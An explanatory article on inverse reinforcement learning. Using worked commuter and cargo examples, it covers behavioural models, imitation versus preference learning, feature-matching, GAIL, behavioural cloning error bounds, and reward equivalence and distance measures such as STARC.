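# Inverse reinforcement learning for imitation and for learning preferences

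## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what are its two purposes?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses the behavior of an agent, which can be a person, an animal or a machine, to infer what it seems to want. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Researchers use IRL for two purposes. Some want to build a machine that behaves as the agent does or performs the task equally well, such as an autopilot that flies like a skilled pilot. Others want to learn the agent's preferences. For example, a biologist may want to know what an animal is seeking, and an economist may want to know how drivers would fare under a different car tax. The same algorithm can serve both purposes, but a reward function good enough for imitation may be useless for learning preferences.

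### States, actions and rewards

IRL's model of behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act from rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), and a commuter's morning trip shows its parts. From home she can take a direct train, which takes 50 minutes, or a 20-minute train to a junction, where she changes. Four times in five she reaches the junction in time, and the rest of the trip takes another 20 minutes. Otherwise she has to wait, and the rest takes 50 minutes. Two equally fast trains leave the junction together, so she can take either.

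The *states* are the situations the commuter can be in: at home, at the junction in time, at the junction late, at the office. The *actions* are the trains she can board. The *dynamics* τ are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Here, she reaches the junction in time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The *reward function* R gives a number R(s, a, s′) to the step from state s, by action a, to state s′. If the commuter cares only about time, the reward for each leg is minus its length in minutes.

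A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always change at the junction" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at home". A commuter who follows a policy collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the *return* is their sum, with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the commuter gives a minute on the second leg the same weight as a minute on the first, and the expected return of changing is −20 + 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−50) = −46, against −50 for the direct train. With γ = 0.9, the expected return of changing is −43.4. *Regret* is the return an agent loses, under the true reward, by following a given policy instead of the best one. At γ = 1, always taking the direct train has a regret of 4 minutes.

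Reinforcement learning finds a policy with a high return for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inverse problem. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of IRL as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. The observed agent is called the *demonstrator*, or the expert when researchers assume that it is good at the task. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formalises the problem as finding the reward that "best explains" a set of recorded sequences of states and actions, given a Markov decision process (MDP) with the reward missing.

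### Why every inference needs a behavioural model

Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related. For example, a commuter who takes the slower train may dislike changing trains, or may want the fastest route and have misread the timetable. The journeys alone are not enough to tell which. The analyst has to assume a *behavioural model*, a rule by which a reward function produces a policy, and use it to work out the reward function from the observed behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that most current IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

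*Optimality* is the simplest. Let Q⋆(s, a) stand for the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on:

Q⋆(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max_b Q⋆(s′, b)]

An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q⋆ in each state.

*Boltzmann rationality* makes room for mistakes:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ⋆(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ⋆(s, b))

The demonstrator has some chance of taking any action, but is more likely to take better ones. The parameter β sets how reliably she does so. At β = 0 the commuter boards at random, and as β grows her choices become close to optimal. With β = 0.25 and the 4-minute advantage above, she changes at the junction on 73% of mornings.

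*Maximal causal entropy* alters the goal itself. The demonstrator maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))]

where H is the Shannon entropy of the action probabilities, which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely, and α is the weight on it. The policy that achieves the maximum again has an exponential form, with a "soft" value in place of Q⋆:

P(a | s) = exp(Qˢ(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Qˢ(s, b)/α)

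Qˢ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γα log Σ_b exp(Qˢ(s′, b)/α)]

The two noisy models differ in how they treat the future. A Boltzmann-rational commuter may make a mistake this morning, but she values each train as though she will make none afterwards. Under maximal causal entropy, a route has extra value if it leaves several good ways to continue. Skalse and Abate's justification is that someone with limited reasoning ability will tend to avoid a plan that is highly sensitive to mistakes. In the example, the two interchangeable trains at the junction add α log 2 to the value of changing. With α = 4, this adds 2.8 minutes and raises the share of mornings on which she changes from 73% to 84%.

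The preferences an analyst infers from behaviour depend a good deal on the assumed model of how the behaviour arises. Suppose a commuter changes at the junction on 84% of mornings and takes the direct train on the rest. An analyst who assumes optimality must conclude that she finds the two routes equally good, because an optimal agent mixes only between equally good actions. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 0.25 would infer that changing is worth 6.6 minutes more to her than the direct train. Under maximal causal entropy with α = 4, the difference is 3.9 minutes. A mismatch between the assumed model and the way the behaviour really arose is called *misspecification*. Even with a correct model, several reward functions usually fit unlimited data equally well, which is called *partial identifiability*.

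Economists developed the same mathematics independently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the maximal-causal-entropy policy coincides with the multinomial logit model, which economists have long used to analyse choices. In the economic model, the commuter always takes the train that is best for her, and her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affected them, such as a heavy bag or rain. In the IRL model, she likes randomising for its own sake. This difference hardly matters for predicting her next trip, but it matters for learning what she wants, because the economic model treats her mornings on the direct train as sensible choices rather than lapses.

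### Two purposes since 2000

Ng and Russell (2000) set out the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the abstract, they propose using IRL for both purposes, "apprenticeship learning to acquire skilled behavior" and ascertaining the reward function that a natural system is optimising. They also found the main obstacle to the second use, which is that the observed policy is optimal for many different reward functions. To choose among these, they used a heuristic that picks the reward function that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. This gives a single answer, but does not guarantee that it is the demonstrator's own reward function.

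An algorithm can learn to imitate an expert without recovering the expert's reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an algorithm that learns a policy matching the expert's average values for certain features of the task. They proved that this policy performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by the expert's unknown reward function, though they conceded that "we may never recover the expert's reward function".

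Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two purposes of IRL, which they call reward learning and apprenticeship learning. They write in their abstract that knowing the reward is sometimes "a goal by itself", as in preference elicitation. One of their examples of reward learning is a poker program that models a human opponent's attitude to money and fondness for certain hands. They measure error in reward learning by the distance between the estimated and the true reward, and error in apprenticeship learning by regret, the value that the learned policy loses under the true reward.

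In economics and decision theory, "preference elicitation" usually involves asking questions. For example, an interviewer might offer someone a series of gambles, picking each one to learn as much as possible from the answer. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to that older literature on inferring utility from queries about behaviour. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the term to IRL and framed the whole problem as preference elicitation, but explicitly set aside the choice of questions. Their observer cannot influence the demonstrator's surroundings and works with whatever behaviour the demonstrator shows. In IRL, then, preference elicitation means inferring what the demonstrator wants from behaviour, whether or not the observer also asks questions.

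One purpose is *imitation*, which means reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour or performing as well as the demonstrator. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes in a footnote that there is no consensus on terminology, and reserves "imitation learning" for methods that learn a policy and "IRL" for methods that learn a reward. That convention classifies methods by what they compute, whereas the two purposes concern how the result will be used, and many people who compute a reward want only the policy. They could skip the reward by using behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning. The usual argument for learning a reward first is that it carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. For example, a policy of changing trains at a junction to save time becomes wrong if the railway speeds up the direct train, but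 a reward for shorter journeys still picks the right route.

Skalse and Abate (2023) write in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when IRL is used for imitation, it is not fundamentally important whether the learned reward matches the demonstrator's true intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. When IRL is used to understand someone's preferences, capturing those intentions is the goal. Their longer 2024 work concludes more generally that the properties an IRL method should have depend on its use. Skalse and Abate say they wrote that work mainly with preferences in mind, so an error they call large might not matter for imitation.

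### A copy, a good policy and a statement of the reward

The division into two purposes is slightly too coarse, because "imitation" can mean two things. It can mean copying the demonstrator's behaviour, including mistakes, or learning a policy that scores well under the demonstrator's reward, whether or not it resembles what the demonstrator did.

Arora and Doshi's survey lists applications including a robot that slips through a patrolled perimeter by learning the patrollers' preferences and route. The robot has to predict what the guards actually do, including any lingering at one corner, because a model of how they ought to patrol would get it caught. The survey also describes a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres through a reward inferred from an expert pilot's flying. In that case, nobody would want the helicopter to copy the pilot's mistakes too.

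Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis measured how much the results of learning a demonstrator's preferences can differ from those of imitation. They generated random decision problems and random mazes, let a simulated agent act in each with Boltzmann-type noise, inferred its reward from its recorded actions, and computed the best policy for the inferred reward. Judged by the demonstrator's own reward and averaged over 100 runs, the main version of their method lost less value than the demonstrator's policy in every setting, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. An exact copy could only have matched the demonstrator. However, the simulated agents erred in the way the method assumed, so the result shows what is possible with a correct behavioural model, but not how well the method would work with people.

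The remaining product is a statement of the reward itself, and Rawat and Rust describe a case that requires one. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the tax has varied so little over time that past behaviour cannot show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what those owners would do, and how well off they would be, under other taxes. Imitating Danish car-buying or choosing a good car for each household would not have shown the effects of a different tax.

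A reward can reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour exactly without describing the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust show how to construct one by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. For the commuter who changes on 84% of mornings, that means −0.17 for changing and −1.83 for the direct train. Under maximal causal entropy with α = 1, this reward reproduces her behaviour exactly, but it only restates her choice probabilities and contains nothing about minutes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove more generally, in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a standard form of IRL that searches over rewards of this kind is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, as behavioural cloning does.

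Arora and Doshi discuss three ways to evaluate the results of inverse reinforcement learning. The first compares the learned policy with the true one, but a difference in a single state may be trivial or may ruin the task. The second compares the learned and true rewards number by number, but a large difference may mean nothing, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the best policy. The third, which they settle on, measures the difference in value between the two policies under the true reward. This is sensible for an autopilot but too lenient for the Danish tax question, because a reward can score perfectly in one environment and still misrepresent what the demonstrator wants. It is therefore more useful to ask which errors matter for each output than to ask whether an inferred reward is correct.

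## When does imitation succeed although the inferred reward is wrong?

Imitation can succeed with a wrong reward if the learned policy matches the expert in everything that the expert's true reward could depend on. The inferred reward is then used only to find that policy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works this way. They wanted to spare engineers from writing a reward by hand. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else, and they said they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for "driving well".

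### Matching features instead of the reward

Abbeel and Ng assume that the designer can list the features of a state that might matter, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. Each state s then has a list φ(s) of k numbers between 0 and 1. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features,

R⋆(s) = w⋆ · φ(s)

where the weights w⋆ are unknown and their absolute values add up to at most 1. The expected return of a policy is then a weighted sum too:

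E[Σₜ γᵗ R⋆(sₜ)] = w⋆ · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return, whatever the weights. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

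|w⋆ · μ(π) − w⋆ · μ_E| ≤ ‖w⋆‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

This holds for every admissible set of weights, so the learner does not need to know which one is true.

To find such a policy, the algorithm alternates between choosing a reward and optimising for it. It starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every listed policy by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise, it uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. After stopping, it computes the mixture of listed policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. The learner carries out the mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start of each episode and following it to the end.

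A policy can match the expert even when the inferred reward is badly wrong. Suppose a plane carries ten crates per flight to a remote camp, and the two features count crates of food and crates of water. The expert always loads five of each, so its feature expectations are μ_E = (5, 5). The algorithm starts from a policy that loads only food, with feature expectations (10, 0). The weights that best separate the expert from this policy are (−0.71, 0.71), which make food harmful and water good. The best policy for this reward loads only water and has feature expectations (0, 10). No weights now favour the expert over both policies at once, so the algorithm stops after inferring only this one reward. Tossing a fair coin before each flight to choose between the two policies gives (5, 5) on average. This mixed policy therefore has the same expected return as the expert, 5w₁ + 5w₂, under every linear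 reward with weights w₁ and w₂.

The weights in each round favor whatever the earlier policies lack compared with the expert, which may have little to do with what the expert wants.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a number of rounds of order

k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε))

and that, for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

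expert trajectories. Neither number depends on how many states there are. The second is very cautious, though. With 64 features, γ = 0.99 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible return, it asks for about 100,000 trajectories at 95% confidence. If the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error of the linear approximation.

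In practice far fewer trajectories were enough. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 blocks, with one feature per block, and gave each block a 10% chance of carrying a reward. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories. A simple mimic, which repeated the expert's action in squares on the expert's recorded trajectories and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. The test favoured the algorithm, which was given the dynamics and a list of features that could represent the true reward exactly.

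The second experiment used a motorway simulator in which the car always travelled faster than the traffic. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the authors chose a policy by inspection. The "nice" driver never hit anyone and spent 60% of the time in the right lane, and the learned policy did almost exactly the same. The "nasty" driver tried to hit as many cars as possible and was colliding 11.7% of the time, against 13.3% for the learned policy. Their lane use matched less closely, with the nasty driver spending 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy 32%.

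The weights behind these policies mostly look sensible, as Abbeel and Ng remark, but they do not reliably show what a driver prefers. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, yet the weights for the two lanes were nearly identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Another driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The learned policy also spent all its time there, with weights of −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The description of that style does not rank the left lane above the right, but the error did no harm because the car never entered either lane.

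### Equal returns from different behaviour

The coin-tossing pilot matches the expert's return without behaving like the expert. Suppose the camp needs both food and water from every flight, so a crate of one is useful only when paired with a crate of the other. The expert delivers five pairs per flight and the coin-tosser delivers none. This does not contradict the theorem, because the number of pairs is not a weighted sum of the two features. If the designer adds the number of pairs as a third feature, the expert has feature expectations of (5, 5, 5) and the coin-tosser has (5, 5, 0), so the coin-tosser no longer matches the expert.

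The list of features therefore determines how much the learner's behaviour can differ from the expert's while still matching its performance. With only a few features, the difference can be large. Adding features reduces it, but the learner then needs more demonstrations to estimate all the feature expectations.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, had a different complaint about matching. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does almost as well as the expert, but "also almost as badly". They suggested using what the designer already knows about the features. If the designer can arrange the features so that more of each is never worse, then all the weights are positive or zero, and they can be scaled to add up to 1. Learning becomes a game in which the learner picks a mixture of policies ψ and an opponent picks the weights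 that make it look worst compared with the expert:

v⋆ = max_ψ min_w [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

The value v⋆ is never negative, because for any weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. After each round, the algorithm shifts weight towards the features on which the current policy does worse than the expert. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The final mixture's return is at least the expert's plus v⋆ − ε. When some policy beats the expert on every feature, v⋆ is positive and the learner does better than the expert whatever the true weights are.

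Syed and Schapire tried this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Their "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8.0 departures per second. One of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms reproduced these figures. Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions or departures. It got the same results without an expert to learn from, so in this case its behavior came entirely from the assumed signs of the features.

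This outcome suits a designer who wants a safe car, but it can't show what the driver wanted, because the assumed signs rule out a liking for collisions. If the driver did want to hit cars, the imitation would be bad too, since the guarantee of doing no worse than the expert also depends on those signs being correct. Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure about a feature to include both it and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, v⋆ falls to zero and the algorithm goes back to copying the expert.

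### A disposable reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, moved towards exact copying instead. They pointed out that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the actions that come out at the end, and asked why one should then go to the expense of learning a reward. They replaced the designer's features with the *occupancy measure*, which is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

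ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

The expected return under any reward R(s, a) is the sum of ρ_π(s, a)R(s, a) over all states and actions, so policies with the same occupancy measure ρ_π have the same expected return under every such reward, linear or not. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one memoryless policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert's policy. The coin-tossing pilot does not match the expert's occupancy measure if the state includes what is already on board, because the expert passes through states with both food and water on the plane and the coin-tosser never does.

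Ho and Ermon proved that if maximum-causal-entropy IRL can choose any reward function, then the best policy for the reward it finds has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The reward acts as a Lagrange multiplier that pushes the policy towards the expert's state-action frequencies. But exact matching is a poor goal with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every situation missing from the recordings.

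Their practical method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), borrows from a technique for generating images. A classifier D(s, a) learns to estimate the probability that a step came from the learner and not from the expert. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with −log D(s, a) as its reward, which is higher for steps that look like the expert's. The two updates alternate. For a fixed policy, the best possible classifier is

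D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_E(s, a))

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. If the copy becomes perfect, D equals ½ everywhere and the reward is the same for every step. All policies are equally good under a constant reward, so the reward at the end of a perfect run contains no information about what the expert wants. The user can throw the classifier away and keep the policy.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained on the true reward. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few trajectories it had. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Matching a fixed list of linear features did worse than acting at random on a task with a four-legged robot, which suggests the list left out something important.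 Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the experts had taken.

### Why infer a reward when the aim is copying?

Behavioural cloning requires no practice, no knowledge of the dynamics and no reward. The traditional argument against it is that its errors compound. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of learning to cross a city from an expert's routes, where cloning might learn to turn right at a particular intersection. After one wrong turn, the cloned driver is on a street the expert never used, so the recordings don't show what to do there. More mistakes become likely, and they lead to even less familiar streets.

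Suppose an episode has H steps, each worth up to 1 unit of reward, and the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is on the expert's path. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, the expected loss can be as high as about εH²/2. With 1,000 steps and one mistake per 10,000 steps, that is 50 units per episode. If the clone could recover immediately from every mistake, it would lose only 0.1 units. A learner that practises with an inferred reward makes mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them.

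Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning need not suffer from this quadratic growth. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable and is already standard in practice. Assume that the expert never randomises and that the set Π of candidate policies is finite and includes the expert's own. Then, with probability 1 − δ,

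J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

where J is the expected return, π̂ is the cloned policy, n is the number of expert trajectories and R is the largest total reward possible in an episode. The length of the episode does not appear. If every step can earn up to 1 unit, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the length, but not to its square.

The proof bounds the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. They follow the same path until their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control. Training with the logarithmic loss keeps it small, and an episode with a disagreement loses at most R in reward. The result also relies on the clone using much the same rule throughout the episode, so that a longer recording provides more data about that rule. If the policy can be entirely different at every step,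 log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic growth returns.

Foster and colleagues checked this by lengthening the episodes in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, while keeping the total reward on the same scale. The clone's regret relative to the expert did not grow in either task, but it did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings need a more complex policy.

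The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the expert randomises, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and in the worst case the number of trajectories needed again grows with H². If Π does not include the expert's policy, the loss can again depend on the length of the episode. Foster and colleagues mainly compared cloning with methods that can ask the expert for advice during training. They note that earlier work found that IRL scales better with episode length when the learner knows the dynamics or can practise. Their result therefore weakens the traditional argument for inferring a reward, but does not remove it.

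A robot's actions, such as steering angles and motor forces, can take any value in a range, so a clone will almost never match the expert's exactly, and counting episodes without any disagreement is not much use. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) similarly objects that the analysis by Foster and colleagues requires a precision that is not feasible in continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a system that is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The cause is feedback between the system and an imperfect copy of the expert. An error that grows by 5% per step, for example, is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

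This growth is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues did not see it in their walking task, although that task has continuous actions. Avoiding it also does not necessarily require a reward. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* finds that expert data covering a wide enough range of situations prevents the problem, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* studies remedies that keep cloning but change how the robot executes actions and how researchers collect the data.

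### When inferring a reward saves demonstrations

A stronger reason to infer a reward is that it may be much simpler than the policy. A driver's reward might need a dozen weights, while the policy has to specify what to do in every traffic situation. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) quantifies this advantage for a method that learns the dynamics by practising and chooses rewards adversarially, somewhat as GAIL does. Let 𝓡 and Π be the sets of candidate rewards and policies, σ² the variance of the return and ε the tolerated loss. When the expert randomises, the method needs a number of demonstrations of order σ² log|𝓡|/ε², while cloning needs σ² log|Π|/ε². The method therefore saves demonstrations when there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. If there is only one candidate reward, it needs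 no demonstrations, because the problem is then ordinary reinforcement learning.

Cloning has the advantage when the expert is consistent but the environment is unpredictable. It then needs on the order of log|Π|/ε demonstrations, while the bound for the reward-based method is still σ² log|𝓡|/ε². Halving the tolerated loss ε therefore doubles the number for cloning and quadruples it for the reward-based method. The reward-based method has to estimate how often the expert ends up in each situation, which depends partly on chance, while cloning only has to learn what the expert does there. For example, missed connections change how often a commuter is stuck at a junction, but not which train she boards there.

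Li and colleagues also compared the methods on three simulated robots, with 64 expert trajectories for each. These are the average scores as a percentage of the expert's:

| Robot | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79% | 89% | 96% |
| Walker2d | 58% | 81% | 90% |
| Humanoid | 6% | 27% | 99% |

Both reward-based methods beat cloning on every robot. GAIL's score of 27% on the humanoid is hard to reconcile with Ho and Ermon's report that it equalled the expert on a humanoid task. Such scores probably depend heavily on the implementation and the amount of practice, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the gaps between their scores.

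Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach a similar conclusion about simplicity for entropy-regularised IRL. When the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the assumed model, the error shrinks at the same rate, d/n, whether one learns a reward with d parameters or clones a policy with d parameters, so learning a reward has no statistical advantage in itself. They recommend IRL when a simple reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning when the policy is simple but no reward in the assumed class would produce it.

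They also identify an advantage that IRL has over cloning. If the reward used to judge the learner belongs to the class that the IRL method searches, the learner's shortfall cannot exceed its largest shortfall under any reward in that class, which the method tries to minimise. This holds even if the learner cannot reproduce the expert's trajectories. Guarantees for cloning bound the difference between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, so they may become useless when no candidate policy comes close to the expert's behaviour. The coin-tossing pilot benefits from the same principle, but the guarantee no longer holds if the class leaves out what the camp needs.

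*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) recommends cloning if the aim is only to imitate the expert in the same environment. Solving the reward problem that the paper studies also solves the imitation problem, but the reverse does not hold, and cloning does not require modelling the dynamics. The case for modelling them is stronger when they may change.

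## When does an inferred reward match the demonstrator's preferences?

An inferred reward can match a demonstrator's preferences even if all its numbers differ from hers. For example, scoring a commuter's trip in minutes attributes the same preferences to her as scoring it in seconds. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that identifying a reward uniquely is often unnecessary, because all the rewards that fit the data may lead to the same outcome in a given application.

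The weakest standard for a match is that the inferred and true rewards have the same best policies. For example, a person's true rewards for coffee, tea and water might be 2, 1 and 0, while a robot infers 2, 0 and 1. Coffee is the best choice under both, but if it runs out, the robot will bring water when the person would rather have tea. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example.

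A stricter standard is that the two rewards have the same policy ordering, meaning they rank all policies the same way, including bad ones and random mixtures. This requires the same strength of preferences as well as the same order. The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1.9, 0) rank the drinks the same way, but a guaranteed tea is worth as much as a coin toss between coffee and water under the first and nearly twice as much under the second.

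The strictest standard is that the rewards give the same ordering in every environment, whatever the dynamics.

### Changes that preserve the policy ordering

Skalse and Abate prove that, for fixed dynamics and discount factor, two rewards rank policies the same way exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over successor states.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as in the change from minutes to seconds.

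*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. In the commuter's case, with γ = 1, let Φ be −20 at the junction in time, −50 at the junction late, and 0 at home and at the office. The first leg of the route with a change now has a reward of −40 if she makes the connection and −70 if she misses it, and the second leg has a reward of 0. This looks like the reward of someone who strongly dislikes the first train and doesn't mind the second, but each complete trip has the same total as before.

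*Redistribution over successor states* changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same:

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)]

The commuter's first leg to the junction has a reward of −20 whether or not she arrives in time. Replacing this with −10 for arriving in time and −60 for arriving late leaves the average at 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−60) = −20. The new reward ranks all policies as before, although it seems to describe someone who especially dislikes being late. Redistribution can also set the rewards of impossible steps to any value.

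The proof, which Skalse and Abate first gave in their earlier paper, relies on expected return being linear in how often a policy takes each step. If two rewards rank all policies the same way, their expected returns therefore satisfy J₁ = aJ₂ + b, with a > 0. Scaling accounts for a, and a potential of −b on the starting states accounts for b. Any remaining difference between the rewards has zero expected return under every policy, and only shaping and redistribution can produce such a difference.

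Many reward functions differ only by these changes. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state, but only 30 dimensions are left after removing shaping and redistribution. If only the best policies have to match, even more reward functions are equivalent. For the drinks machine, any reward function that gives coffee the highest reward will do.

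Requiring a match in every environment removes most of this freedom. If the commuter began to miss half her connections, the redistributed reward for the first leg would average −35 instead of −20. Skalse and Abate show that if the two rewards must agree on every gamble over whole trajectories from the same starting state, they can differ only by shaping and scaling.

This is slightly stricter than giving the same policy ordering under all dynamics. Suppose only pulling a lever earns reward. One reward function gives 1 if the machine then stays on and 0.5 if it switches off, and another swaps these values. Pulling the lever has positive expected reward whatever the odds of each outcome, so both functions rank policies the same way in every environment. No policy can choose whether the machine stays on, so behaviour cannot reveal which outcome the demonstrator prefers.

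### Measuring the distance between rewards

An inferred reward is rarely exactly equivalent to the true one, so researchers need a measure of how far apart they are. Euclidean distance is a poor choice because it changes with the scale of the rewards. For example, the rewards (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0.02) are only 0.03 apart, although they rank the drinks in opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that avoid this problem. The name stands for "standardised reward comparison", and the calculation has three steps:

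1. *Canonicalise.* Replace each reward R with a standard representative c(R) of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution.
2. *Normalise.* Divide c(R) by its length, which removes the effect of scaling. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. *Compare.* Measure the distance between the results.

Skalse and Abate's standard version takes the shortest equivalent reward as c(R) and halves the Euclidean distance at the end, so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

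d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

The drinks machine has one state and three actions, so shaping can only add the same number to all three rewards. The shortest equivalent reward has an average of zero. Subtracting the average turns (2, 1, 0) into (1, 0, −1), and dividing by its length, √2, gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). The reward (20, 10, 0) gives the same result. The reward (2, 0, 1) becomes (0.71, −0.71, 0), which is a distance of 1 from (0.71, 0, −0.71), or 0.5 after halving.

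| Rewards | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) | 20.1 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | 2.8 | 1 |
| (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0.02) | 0.03 | 1 |

In larger problems it can be easier to canonicalise with the values of some fixed policy π, such as acting at random:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

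where V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when following π. For the commuter, this gives 2 for changing at the junction, −2 for the direct train and 0 for every later leg. The shaped and redistributed versions of her reward give exactly the same numbers.

After normalisation, all that remains of the commuter's preferences is that changing is better than going direct. Someone who doesn't care about time but enjoys passing through the junction because of its café would have a reward at a STARC distance of 0 from hers. A match in policy ordering therefore shows agreement only about the choices the environment offers.

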